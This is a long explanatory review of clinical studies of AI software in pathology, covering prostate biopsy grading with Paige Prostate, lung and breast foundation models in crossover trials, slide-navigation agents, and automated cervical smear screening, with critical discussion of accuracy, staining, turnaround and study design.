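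Software reached the specialists' level in the PANDA challenge, a 2020 contest in which 1,290 developers trained algorithms on 10,616 biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, reported agreement between leading entries and specialists, with weighted kappas of 0.862 and 0.868, on American and European slides that the developers had never seen. They called for trials on current patients. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* reports that later tests on outside data have often shown weaker performance, which makes such trials more important.

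### Second read, then concurrent read

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases that 11 specialist pathologists reported over about two years from June 2022. The pathologists used Paige Prostate, from the company Fuchs founded, in 1,049 of them. Its developers trained it at Memorial Sloan Kettering with the slide-level labels that Campanella and colleagues had used. One module labels each slide "suspicious" or "not suspicious" and marks the most suspicious spot with a crosshair. Another suggests a Gleason score, colours in the patterns and measures the tumour.

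The hospitals, which the paper calls A, B and C without saying which is which, introduced the software in steps. They first reported 564 cases without it. After a short pilot, hospitals A and B reported 386 cases using the software as a second read. The pathologist examined the case as usual, ordered any IHC or second opinion, and locked in a diagnosis before seeing the software's result. If the two differed on whether the case contained cancer, or on its highest Grade Group, the pathologist had to order IHC or consult a colleague before sign-out. Disagreements between Groups 4 and 5 were exempt because they rarely affect treatment. In the last phase, all three hospitals reported 604 cases using the software as a concurrent read. Pathologists could consult it whenever they liked and did not have to act on a disagreement.

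Hospital C stopped using the second read after 11 cases because the compulsory checks and data entry took too long. Some of this work was research paperwork that a hospital wouldn't need in routine use, but a pathologist who finishes a case and then goes over it again is still unlikely to save time. The study therefore measured changes in diagnosis with the second read and savings in time and staining with the concurrent read, but it did not show that hospitals can get both at once.

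### Twenty-one changed reports

In the second-read phase, pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%) after seeing the software's result. They raised the grade in 12, lowered it in seven, and changed two from benign to something more serious. Panels of pathologists and cancer doctors judged that five of the changes (1.3% of the 386 reports) could have affected the patient's care.

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Possible effect | What the patient had |
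|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Surveillance became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Surveillance was no longer an option | Surgery |
| Benign | Grade Group 1 | Surveillance for a cancer otherwise unreported | Surveillance |
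| Benign | ASAP | Earlier repeat biopsy if PSA rises | PSA monitoring |

Atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) is the label for a small group of glands that look suspicious but do not justify a diagnosis of cancer.

Browning and colleagues estimate that the software could improve the reports on 3,000 to 5,000 of the UK's 70,000 to 100,000 prostate biopsies each year. The same calculation gives about 900 to 1,300 changes that might affect care. The rate behind that second figure comes from only five cases and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 3%.

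The final grade matched the software's in nine of the 19 regraded cases and the second pathologist's in 18. In two cases, the first pathologist gave Group 3 and the software gave Group 4, but the final grade was Group 2. In another, the first pathologist and the software both gave Group 4, but the second pathologist gave Group 3, which became the final grade.

In cases like these, the software helped mainly by prompting a colleague to look. Pathologists ordered an extra check in 158 of the 386 cases (41%), and one check in seven or eight led to a change. A colleague reviewing 158 randomly chosen cases might also have changed some grades, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much the software's choice of cases added. At hospital B, a second pathologist already re-reports every prostate biopsy, so some of the nine changes there might have been made anyway.

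There were so many checks because the software and the pathologists often disagreed. They chose the same Grade Group in 64% of cancers at hospital A (kappa 0.51) and 51% at hospital B (kappa 0.38), and were more than one group apart in 7% and 13%. These kappas aren't comparable with PANDA's much higher ones because, judging by the percentages, they appear to be unweighted, which means they treat every disagreement alike. Browning and colleagues consider the software's agreement with the pathologists similar to the pathologists' agreement with one another, but in a grading exercise before the study the pathologists reached a kappa of 0.63. The software's kappas are closer to the 0.4 to 0.5 that the paper cites for general pathologists.

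### The stain a pathologist held back

In the case that went from benign to Grade Group 1, the pathologist had already noticed the tiny group of glands that turned out to be cancer. They thought it was probably benign and had considered ordering IHC to make sure. Knowing they would see the software's result next, they locked in "benign". The software marked the spot as suspicious, as they had expected, and they then ordered IHC, which led to the diagnosis of cancer.

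Browning and colleagues count this as a diagnosis changed by the software, and as one of the five that could have affected care. But they say the pathologist would have ordered IHC anyway if the software had not been available. The locked diagnosis was therefore not what the patient would have received in ordinary practice. They conclude that describing the software as catching cancers a pathologist "missed" is too simple, since having the software probably changes how the pathologist decides.

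The software may also have made pathologists more cautious. ASAP made up 6% of cases at hospital A before the software arrived, 9% during the second read and 4% during the concurrent read. Browning and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, or that pathologists looked harder when they knew the software would check their answer.

The delay did no harm here because the software flagged the right spot. If it had not, finding the cancer would have depended on the pathologist returning to a doubt they had already set aside. Unlike the Utrecht laboratory in the lymph node trial, the English hospitals did not stain every specimen that looked negative. Their pathologists ordered IHC when they were unsure, so anything that made them more certain also made them less likely to order it.

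### Fewer stains, and faster reports at one hospital

The table compares the concurrent-read phase with the cases reported before the software was introduced.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with IHC, before | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with IHC, concurrent read | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |
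| Adjusted change in turnaround, hours (95% interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to 20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to 3.4) |

The odds are the number of cases with IHC divided by the number without. At hospital A they fell from 0.64 (118/185) to 0.32 (81/255), which gives the odds ratio of 0.50. The share of cases with IHC fell by less than half at all three hospitals, by 38% at A, 46% at B and 48% at C.

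This is the study's most convincing result, because it appeared at all three hospitals and was large at each. The pathologists had not expected it, and only one of the eight who answered the final survey thought the software might reduce IHC requests. Still, every "before" case predated every "after" case at the same hospital, so a fall in requests caused by some other change in staining habits would also be credited to the software.

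Fewer stains are a benefit only if pathologists don't miss cancers as a result. Software needs "virtually flawless" sensitivity to justify skipping IHC, according to *Less Stain, More Gain*, an article by the developers of a similar system. Browning and colleagues cite as reassurance that the mix of benign, ASAP and cancer diagnoses did not change significantly between the two phases. But a few missed cancers would not show up in such a test. Even the fall in the share of benign cases at hospital C, from 34% to 23%, was not statistically significant.

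Turnaround, the time from a specimen's arrival in the laboratory to sign-out, fell significantly only at hospital A, where the average went from 163 hours to 131. After adjustment for the mix of diagnoses, the fall was 30.1 hours. Fewer stains can't directly explain a fall this large. IHC requests dropped by about 15 per 100 cases, so each avoided request would have had to save about 200 hours, which is longer than the average case took. Faster reading can't explain it either, because reading the slides takes minutes.

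Most of the saving must therefore have come from cases spending less time waiting. Software could shorten the wait indirectly by letting pathologists finish more cases at the first sitting, but better staffing or a smaller backlog could also shorten it. Two facts suggest the software helped. All four pathologists at hospital A became faster, and Browning and colleagues know of no major change in how the laboratories worked. Hospital A had also built the software into its laboratory system, so pathologists could open it directly from the case. Pathologists at hospital B finish reports in time for weekly treatment meetings instead of releasing each one when it is ready, which may have hidden any gain. Hospital C's estimated saving was almost as large as hospital A's but much less certain, and only two of its four pathologists took part in both phases.

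### How far to trust a negative result

The surveyed pathologists ranked the software as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. All eight were confident that such a case would usually prove benign. Yet in the second-read phase, the negative predictive value for whole cases was only 76.7% at hospital A and 83.3% at hospital B.

Those percentages are based on 54 cases in which the software flagged no slide. Pathologists diagnosed 43 of them as benign, nine as ASAP and two as cancer. If only a missed cancer counts as an error, the NPV rises from 80% to 96%. That choice is defensible because pathologists have no clear criteria for ASAP and often disagree on it, and some of the nine diagnoses may reflect the extra caution at hospital A. But an ASAP diagnosis can lead to closer monitoring and another biopsy. *Revolutionizing Pathology with Artificial Intelligence*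 also describes Paige Prostate as classing ASAP as suspicious, and by that standard the software missed all nine cases.

The NPV is also low because so few of these patients had benign biopsies. At hospital A, 84% of the second-read cases were cancer or ASAP. If half had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an NPV of about 95%. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, an earlier study of 100 patients, reported a patient-level NPV of 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 91%.

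The results look better in the concurrent phase, where 114 of the 120 unflagged cases were benign, six were ASAP and none were cancer. However, the pathologists could see the software's result before they decided, and their decision was also the reference standard. A cancer that both the software and the pathologists missed would therefore count as a correct negative.

Specificity at hospital A also rose, from 59% in the second-read phase to 90% in the concurrent phase, although the hospital used the same software in both. Browning and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the small number of benign cases. That explanation is hard to accept because the two confidence intervals (42% to 74% and 80% to 96%) do not overlap. Pathologists may have agreed more readily with a result they had already seen, or the cases may have been different, but there is no way to tell from the study.

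The 11 pathologists could not have learned much from their own experience about when to distrust a negative result. In the two main phases, they saw 174 cases between them that the software had not flagged, about 16 each. Only two of these contained a recognised cancer, so most of the pathologists cannot have knowingly seen the software miss one.

Browning and colleagues warn against over-reliance on the software and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide. That would preserve the pathologist as a check on the software, but it limits the savings from a negative result mostly to tests the pathologist would otherwise have ordered.

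### The claim of better accuracy

The paper concludes that the software can improve diagnostic accuracy. To establish that, the researchers would need to know whether the 21 changes in diagnosis were corrections, and nobody independent judged this. They had only the final report, whose author had seen the software's result and had often consulted a colleague who knew both earlier opinions.

The researchers defend this approach by noting that the study took place in a working service, where waiting for an expert panel would have delayed patients' reports, and that a pathologist giving a second opinion normally knows what the first one thought. Both points are fair, but a panel could have reviewed the stored images afterwards without being told who or what had proposed each grade.

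Once a surgeon has removed the prostate, a pathologist can grade the whole tumour and check the biopsy grade against it. Six of the 19 regraded patients had that operation. Browning and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they cite one from Portugal, by Eloy and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*. In the Portuguese study, biopsy grades matched the grades after surgery more closely when pathologists had used Paige Prostate. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports an earlier reader study in which the software raised the sensitivity of 18 pathologists from 88.7% to 96.6%. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it comes mainly from other studies.

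The participants were specialists, most of them experienced, who volunteered and were interested in AI. Browning and colleagues argue that the results therefore probably understate the benefit, because general pathologists report most prostate biopsies and gained more from the software in earlier studies. That is plausible for accuracy but less clear for safety, since a generalist may be less able to recognise when the software is wrong.

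Paige helped to design the study and write the paper, and two of the authors worked for the company during the study or afterwards. ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), the study's registry entry, lists one of the two as its scientific contact. The researchers say that public money funded the work and that Paige had no part in analysing or interpreting the data.

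They also acknowledge that they did not follow patients' health, which would take five to ten years for prostate cancer. The claim in the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* is therefore better supported if "safely" means that the hospitals ran the software without disrupting their service. The study could not show how many cancers pathologists missed while using it.

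### Utrecht, and the question of cost

UMC Utrecht tested Paige Prostate with 82 patients in CONFIDENT-P, a sister trial to its lymph node study. The hospital again alternated between two methods every two weeks. In the control weeks, the laboratory stained every biopsy with both H&E and IHC. In the software weeks, pathologists read the H&E slides with the software. They ordered IHC for every slide they considered negative, and for other slides only if they needed it. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that IHC use per detected cancer fell by 45% (95% confidence interval 28% to 61%).

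In CONFIDENT-P, however, pathologists gained the software and permission to skip IHC, previously compulsory, at the same time. Even without software, a pathologist who sees obvious cancer can do without IHC, and the English hospitals stained only 26% to 40% of cases before they had any software. A fairer control group would also have been free to skip the stain. Despite its before-and-after design, Articulate Pro is the better test of whether the software itself reduces staining, but CONFIDENT-P has the better safeguard, because a cancer that both the pathologist and the software overlooked on H&E would still go for IHC.

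The Utrecht pathologists were more confident with the software, reporting high or fairly high confidence in 80% of diagnoses, compared with 56% without it. Their median time per slide was 139 seconds with the software and 112 without, but this difference could be due to chance. *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, an abstract by Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues, reports that Paige funded the research.

At €50 per stain, the saving was €1,700. At the same price, and with one stain per request, the fall in IHC at the English hospitals would save roughly €600 to €1,000 per 100 cases. An average case had between eight and nine slides, so this is about €1 a slide, before paying for the software. The saving would be larger if some of the avoided requests had been for several stains. Browning and colleagues leave the full cost analysis to a separate paper by York Health Economics Consortium, and the detailed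 survey and interviews with pathologists to other papers.

NICE is now assessing eight such products for the NHS. Its protocol compares them with pathologists working without AI, on accuracy, workflow, patients' outcomes and cost. Under the draft scope, hospitals may use the software as a second read, as a first read, or to sort cases before a pathologist sees them (triage). Articulate Pro did not test the software as a first read or for triage. A pathologist examined the biopsy and signed the report in all 1,049 cases with the software.

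## A lung pathology model that handles many tasks, and assistants that draft diagnoses

The programs for lymph nodes and prostate biopsies each handled one or two tasks on one kind of tissue. A shadow on a lung scan leads to many more tasks for pathologists. They have to decide whether a biopsy contains cancer, which type it is, and whether it began in the lung or spread there from another organ. During surgery, they may have 15 to 20 minutes to judge a frozen section that determines how much lung the surgeon removes. Afterwards, they examine the removed tissue for signs that the cancer is spreading. A laboratory using single-purpose software would need a separate program for each task.

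*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PulmoFoundation, a single model for 32 lung pathology tasks.

### One network with 32 add-ons

The researchers started from Virchow2, a general foundation model already trained on 3.1 million slides of many cancers. They continued the training on 88 million tiles from 39,503 lung slides, leaving the original network unchanged and adjusting only extra parameters, about 0.3% of the total. They then trained a separate add-on for each task.

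This makes a new question much easier to add. The researchers built an add-on for detecting cancer along nerves using data from 186 patients, only 36 of whom had it. They kept a fifth of the patients for testing, which is too few for a precise result. The AUC was 0.915, with a confidence interval from 0.782 to 1.000.

Accuracy also has to be measured separately for each task. The table compares results on stored slides from Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, where the model was largely developed, with results on slides from patients who came to the same hospital between October 2024 and November 2025.

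| Task | AUC, stored slides | AUC, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy: benign or malignant | 0.970 | 0.992 |
| Frozen section: benign or malignant | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Surgical specimen: adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| Surgical specimen: which of six tumour types | 0.911 | 0.868 |
| Surgical specimen: spread to lymph nodes, predicted from the main tumour | 0.975 | 0.849 |

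The average AUC across 11 tasks was 0.923 for the 1,357 new patients, but performance dropped on the task in the last row, where the model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. The team describes the new patients as consecutive cases in their natural proportions, but the comparison of three tumour types has exactly 200 invasive adenocarcinomas and the comparison of six types has exactly 150. The researchers seem to have capped the number of cases of common types.

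The diagnosing pathologists could not see the predictions, so the model affected nobody's care. Guo and colleagues used the results to estimate how much work it could save. They proposed that when the model predicted malignancy with high confidence, one pathologist could sign out the case without a second review. That would have applied to 68.8% of the biopsies, all of them malignant, and 83.0% of the frozen sections, of which about two in 225 were benign. Those two benign cases would have missed the review most likely to catch the model's error.

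The real error rate could be higher. The researchers decided in advance that at least 99% of such predictions must be correct, but they used the same patients to choose the cut-off scores that met this target. The cut-offs still need to be tested on other patients.

### The crossover trial

The team tested the model with pathologists in a crossover trial, in which every reader works both with and without the software. Eight pathologists took part, four with more than five years' experience in the specialty and four with less. Each read 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, and was randomly assigned to use the software in either the first round or the second. When using it, they saw the model's prediction while examining the slides. The trial produced 5,264 readings with the software and the same number without.

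| Task | Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy: began in the lung or spread there | 129 | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Frozen section: benign or malignant | 99 | 76.8% | 88.0% |
| Surgical specimen: adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 270 | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Surgical specimen: organ where a metastasis began | 160 | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| All | 658 | 83.2% | 91.7% |

All eight pathologists improved, the juniors by 12.5 percentage points on average and the seniors by 4.4. Median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds, and mean confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale. The gain was about as large in the first round alone, so it did not come from remembering the cases. Agreement between the pathologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76, but people who see the same prediction tend to agree whether or not it is right.

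Guo and colleagues counted harm in two ways. The first, "accuracy loss", covers every case that a pathologist diagnosed correctly without the software and incorrectly with it, whatever the software had predicted. This happened in 32 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.6%), while a wrong diagnosis became right in 477 (9.1%). The second, stricter measure includes only losses in which the software's prediction was wrong and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it, which happened in 12 pairs (0.2%).

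In at least 19 of the other 20 losses, the pathologist was right without the software, then gave a wrong answer after seeing its correct prediction. This is most likely because people don't always give the same answer twice. Both harm rates also depend on how often the software is wrong. It was rarely wrong in this trial, but when it was, the pathologists usually followed it.

The software displayed a wrong prediction in 15 of the 658 cases, or 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. It was right 97.7% of the time, while the pathologists using it were right 91.7% of the time. They made roughly 440 errors while using it, and in about 340 of those the software had displayed the correct answer. As with the lymph node software, people lost accuracy by rejecting correct predictions.

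The software may not do as well elsewhere. The original pathologist had expressed uncertainty about all 99 frozen sections. In earlier tests on such cases, PulmoFoundation and the four general models compared with it all reached an AUC of at least 0.999, higher than any of them reached on the hospital's ordinary frozen sections. Cases that puzzle pathologists should not be easier than ordinary ones for all five models. The benign and malignant slides may have differed in some way unrelated to disease, such as how the laboratory prepared them.

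The results for metastases raise a similar doubt. On biopsies from Nanfang, all five models separated lung cancers from metastases perfectly. On surgical specimens from two other hospitals, PulmoFoundation's AUCs for the same task were 0.902 and 0.869.

### The breast model and LitePath

Two more crossover studies found gains of similar size. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRAVE, a general model adapted to breast tissue using 57,271 slides and tested on 34 tasks. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents LitePath, a small model for hospitals without powerful computers. LitePath learned to reproduce the output of three much larger networks and runs on a $249 device. In its crossover study, four readers judged whether a lung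 tumour had begun in the lung or spread there.

| Model | Pathologists | Readings | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulmoFoundation | 8 | 10,528 | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| BRAVE | 8 | 3,824 | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| LitePath | 4 | 960 | 85.4% | 95.0% |

(BRAVE's figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, which stops a common category from dominating the result.)

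The three papers are not independent confirmations, because Hao Chen of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is a senior author of all three and Nanfang Hospital's pathology department took part in each.

In the LitePath study, the software raised the two juniors' accuracy from 77.5% to 92.1%, nearly the level of the seniors without it, and the seniors' accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. It cut errors by about two-thirds in both groups, from 54 to 19 for the juniors and from 16 to 5 for the seniors. The juniors gained about three times as many percentage points because they had more errors to begin with.

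Cai and colleagues also report that 21 of the 480 pairs of readings (4.4%) went from right to wrong with the software, 17 of them by juniors. That is about seven times the 0.6% rate in the PulmoFoundation trial, where the tasks were similar. The higher figure seems more believable, because two readings of a difficult slide several weeks apart will sometimes differ even without software.

Xu and colleagues go further than the other two teams in suggesting what pathologists could stop reading. In tests on new patients at three hospitals, they found that BRAVE could "safely" exclude 76.9% of the negative biopsies from routine review, with an NPV of 95.3%. This means that about one in 21 of the excluded biopsies contained cancer. For a woman biopsied because of a lump, that is a high risk to accept without anyone looking at the slide.

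### Searching the slide and writing about it

All the models described so far choose from a fixed list of answers. PulmoFoundation, for example, can trace a metastasis only to the bowel, breast, kidney or liver. It cannot correctly identify the origin of a melanoma that has spread from the skin, because skin is not on its list.

One response is to train software to flag tissue that looks unusual, even if it cannot name the disease. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarises an evaluation by Dippel and colleagues of models that look for uncommon changes in stomach and bowel biopsies. The best model was highly accurate at detecting cancers it had never been trained on, but it missed some subtle changes. It could therefore alert a pathologist to a rare cancer, but tissue it did not flag could still be abnormal.

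Another response is to have the software answer in words, as PathChat does when it discusses pathology images with its user. *JevNavAgent* (2026) lists PathChat among the systems that work on a region of the slide rather than the whole. If a pathologist has to choose the region, they still have to search the slide themselves. Giving such a model a small overview of the whole slide does not solve the problem because, according to *JevNavAgent*, the cells are then too blurred to make out, and models tend to answer "yes" when asked about a small abnormality they can't resolve.

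Newer systems, called navigation agents, also search the slide. According to AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent agents chart a new path for pathology*, they treat reviewing a slide as a series of decisions about where to move, when to zoom in and when to stop. Zhi Huang's group at the University of Pennsylvania published a study of such agents in *Nature* in July 2026. In Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, Huang compares the process to a search-and-rescue helicopter crew scanning the landscape before swooping in for a closer look.

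Pathology reports give the conclusion but not where the pathologist looked or why. In a Chinese-language interview, 网易's *对话宾大黄治* (2026), Huang says that training a model only on images and reports is like leaving a medical student alone with a textbook. The group wanted training to be more like a senior doctor teaching a trainee at the microscope.

*Pathology-CoT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group, explains how they did this for bowel cancer in lymph nodes. They recorded eight Stanford pathologists panning and zooming over 137 slides from 25 patients, for 10.6 hours in total. A program reduced the recordings to a list of broad looks and brief close-ups, each with its position on the slide. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then wrote a reason for each look, and two other pathologists approved, corrected or rejected each reason. The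 recordings show where the first pathologists looked, but the reasons are a model's guesses that other pathologists accepted or corrected.

The resulting system, Pathology-o3, proposes regions to examine on a new slide. A vision-language model describes a close-up of each region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis. A pathologist can check this diagnosis more easily than a single score because the system shows which regions it used and its description of each one.

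The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' system is still poor. On 321 slides from Sweden, it found 97.6% of those with cancer, but only 62.9% of the slides it flagged had cancer, and its overall accuracy was 69.4%. Those figures imply false alarms on about six in ten healthy slides. The general-purpose models of 2025 did much worse, and in the best of them only 23.5% of positive results were correct. Wang and colleagues did not compare their system with conventional software that scores every tile, because such software needs much more computing and cannot easily learn from recorded behaviour. They showed that recordings of pathologists help a vision-language model find cancer, but did not test whether searching like a pathologist works better than checking the whole slide.

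*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) reports a test of how well automated search chooses which parts of a slide to view. Pathologists made diagnoses from sequences of views without knowing who or what had chosen them. On average, they were right 89.7% of the time when another pathologist had chosen the views, and slightly less often when the best automated search had.

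Wang and colleagues' experiment also gives some idea of how much time a drafting assistant could save. The two pathologists who reviewed the model's descriptions left more than 80% of them unchanged. Checking and correcting a description took 16 to 19 seconds on average, compared with 85 to 106 seconds to choose a region and type one from scratch. The researchers measured only speed, so the pathologists may have approved some wrong descriptions.

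Specialists remain cautious about such assistants. The developers of TeamPath, which supports diagnosis and summarises images, write in the University of Tokyo's *Nature Communicationsに当研究室の論文が採録* (2026) that pathology models combining images and text often lack rigorous diagnostic reasoning. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026) concludes that TITAN, a foundation model for whole slides, needs more validation before clinical use.

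### Whether this amounts to diagnosis

In the PulmoFoundation trial, software did better than eight qualified pathologists at deciding whether tissue was malignant, what type of cancer it was and where it began. These tasks are much closer to diagnosis than outlining suspicious spots, so the trial supports the claim that software can now do the central part of a pathologist's job. In the interview with 网易, Huang argues that a more accurate model has little value if the patient would receive the same treatment anyway. The lung tasks largely do affect treatment, since some drugs for adenocarcinoma are unsuitable for squamous cell carcinoma, and a metastasis needs treatment suited to the organ it came from.

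But the readers in the trial had to make these decisions from H&E slides alone. In practice, a pathologist who suspects that a lung tumour is a metastasis would normally check whether the patient has had cancer before and order IHC. Guo and colleagues used that information, along with genetic tests where available, to establish the correct answers. The readers' 79.7% accuracy on biopsies without the software reflects how hard the question is from H&E alone, and is a poor guide to how often their signed reports would be wrong. The software may help less when the pathologist has the patient's history and an IHC result.

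The choice of cases also matters. Half the tumours in the LitePath study were metastases because the researchers selected 60 of each kind. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the frozen sections came from patients whose original reports included phrases such as "defer to permanent sections". Deferring can be the right answer during an operation, but the trial gave credit only for "benign" or "malignant".

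The finding that software can read H&E slides very well still holds, at least at the hospital where its developers trained it, but the trial is limited as evidence about replacing the person who makes the diagnosis. The study of new patients excluded 136 biopsies, more than a third of those otherwise eligible, mostly because neither H&E nor IHC had given a definite diagnosis and no later operation had settled it. The researchers could not score the model on these cases without a correct answer. Pathologists still had to report them and advise the treating doctor on whether to repeat the biopsy, run another test or wait, a decision that none of PulmoFoundation's 32 tasks covers.

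## Cervical smears, where a machine was allowed to dismiss slides alone

Campanella and colleagues in 2019, and Xu and colleagues in 2026, calculated how many slides pathologists could leave unread if they trusted the software. US regulators had already allowed some cervical screening slides to go unread in 1998. Using a machine that predates today's deep-learning systems, a laboratory could report up to a quarter of its slides as normal without anyone looking at them.

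### Who read the smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. Doctors use it to find abnormal cells before they become cancer. If the smear is worrying, the woman has a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and often a biopsy. Pathologists grade any precancer in the biopsy as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3. CIN2 and CIN3 need treatment, but CIN1 usually does not.

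Pathologists had handed over most normal smears to other staff long before they could hand them to a machine. Most smears are normal. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that 3.6 million women aged 25 to 64 had a smear in England in 2008–09, and about 6.7% of them had an abnormal result. Laboratory staff called cytotechnologists, or cytoscreeners in Britain, searched each slide from edge to edge for a few abnormal cells. A colleague then gave the negative slides a 90-second "rapid review", and senior staff reported the slides that looked abnormal. American cytotechnologists could also complete a negative result themselves and passed abnormal slides to a pathologist.

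Searching slides is tiring, and English guidelines limited screeners to five hours a day at the microscope, with a complete break at least every two hours.

### AutoPap and the slides with no further review

The AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, started as a check on human screeners, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version for this quality control in September 1995. Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA's records, dates the approval of a later version for primary screening, the first reading of a slide, to 5 May 1998.

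The 1998 approval let the machine mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing "no further review", so laboratory staff did not have to read them. The machine also had to select at least 15% for a second human reading. The approval excluded slides the laboratory considered high-risk, and it required trained staff to run the machine under a qualified supervisor or laboratory director.

NeoPath had tested the system on more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the system produced fewer false negatives and false positives than usual practice. The FDA's outside advisers voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

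After a merger and a change of owner, the AutoPap became the BD FocalPoint. It scans the slides and ranks them by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. The lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, go into the "no further review" category, and the laboratory can file them as negative. The machine divides the rest into five equal groups (quintiles), with the most suspicious slides in the first. It sets aside slides with technical problems for staff.

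Dismissing slides is easier than diagnosing them, because the machine only has to find a group of slides that are very unlikely to contain an abnormality. It doesn't have to name abnormalities, and it can leave doubtful slides to a person.

### Twenty-two fields of view

The rival ThinPrep Imaging System cannot dismiss any slide. The FDA approved it on 6 June 2003, according to Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, which reproduces the agency's review. The machine selects 22 fields of view (the area visible through the microscope at one time), and a motorised microscope shows them to the cytotechnologist in turn. A full reading covers about 120 fields. The cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but must read the whole slide if any looks abnormal.

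The figure of 22 fields came from a small experiment in which two cytotechnologists read 208 slides in full and then with different numbers of selected fields. Of the 18 abnormal cases, they missed three and none respectively in the full reading, four and three with 15 fields, two and one with 20, and five and two with 25. The company, Cytyc, chose 20 fields and added two more for clusters of cells. Seeing more of a slide should not make abnormal cells harder to find, so the extra misses at 25 fields probably came from the readers' own inconsistency, which the experiment was too small to separate from the effect of the number of fields.

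In the much larger main approval study, eight cytotechnologists at four laboratories read 9,550 slides without the machine and then, at least 48 days later, with it. Cytyc's *Imaging System*, the product label, reports that sensitivity for any abnormality rose from 75.6% to 82.0%. The difference for high-grade abnormalities was not statistically significant. The reference standard was the opinion of three pathologists looking at the same slides, so the study could not show whether the women had precancer in the tissue.

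### The Manchester trial

MAVARIC, a publicly funded British trial, used biopsies to answer that question. Kitchener and colleagues included 72,837 smears collected from women in Greater Manchester between March 2006 and February 2009. They randomly assigned a third to manual reading only and two-thirds to both manual and machine-assisted reading. About half the slides in the second group went through a newer version of FocalPoint that guides the screener to ten fields, and half through the ThinPrep system.

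Screeners reading a slide manually did not know whether it would also have an assisted reading. When the two results differed, doctors acted on the worse one. This protected the women and meant that a biopsy could reveal what one method had missed. Women with mildly abnormal smears had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and went for colposcopy if it was positive.

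Doctors found CIN2 or worse in 707 women whose smears had both readings. A "positive" reading in the table is one that would have led to a colposcopy referral.

| | Assisted reading positive | Assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Manual reading detected 660 of these lesions and assisted reading 608. The relative sensitivity was

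608 / 660 = 0.92

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.95. Assisted reading therefore found 8% fewer of the lesions that need treatment. For CIN3 or worse it found 5% fewer. It gave slightly fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against 96.8%, but Kitchener and colleagues did not consider that gain clinically important.

After nearly three years of practice, screeners took an average of 1.3 minutes for the first reading of a slide with the ThinPrep system and 1.6 with FocalPoint, compared with 5.3 or 5.4 without the machines. The researchers estimated that a screener could get through 60% to 80% more slides in a working day, which also includes other tasks. The cost of finding each lesion was almost the same with or without the machines, because spending on equipment offset the savings on staff.

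To find out why assisted reading had missed lesions, the researchers re-examined 61 of the 83 slides that only manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them. The other 15 were the machine's errors, including six slides it had dismissed outright.

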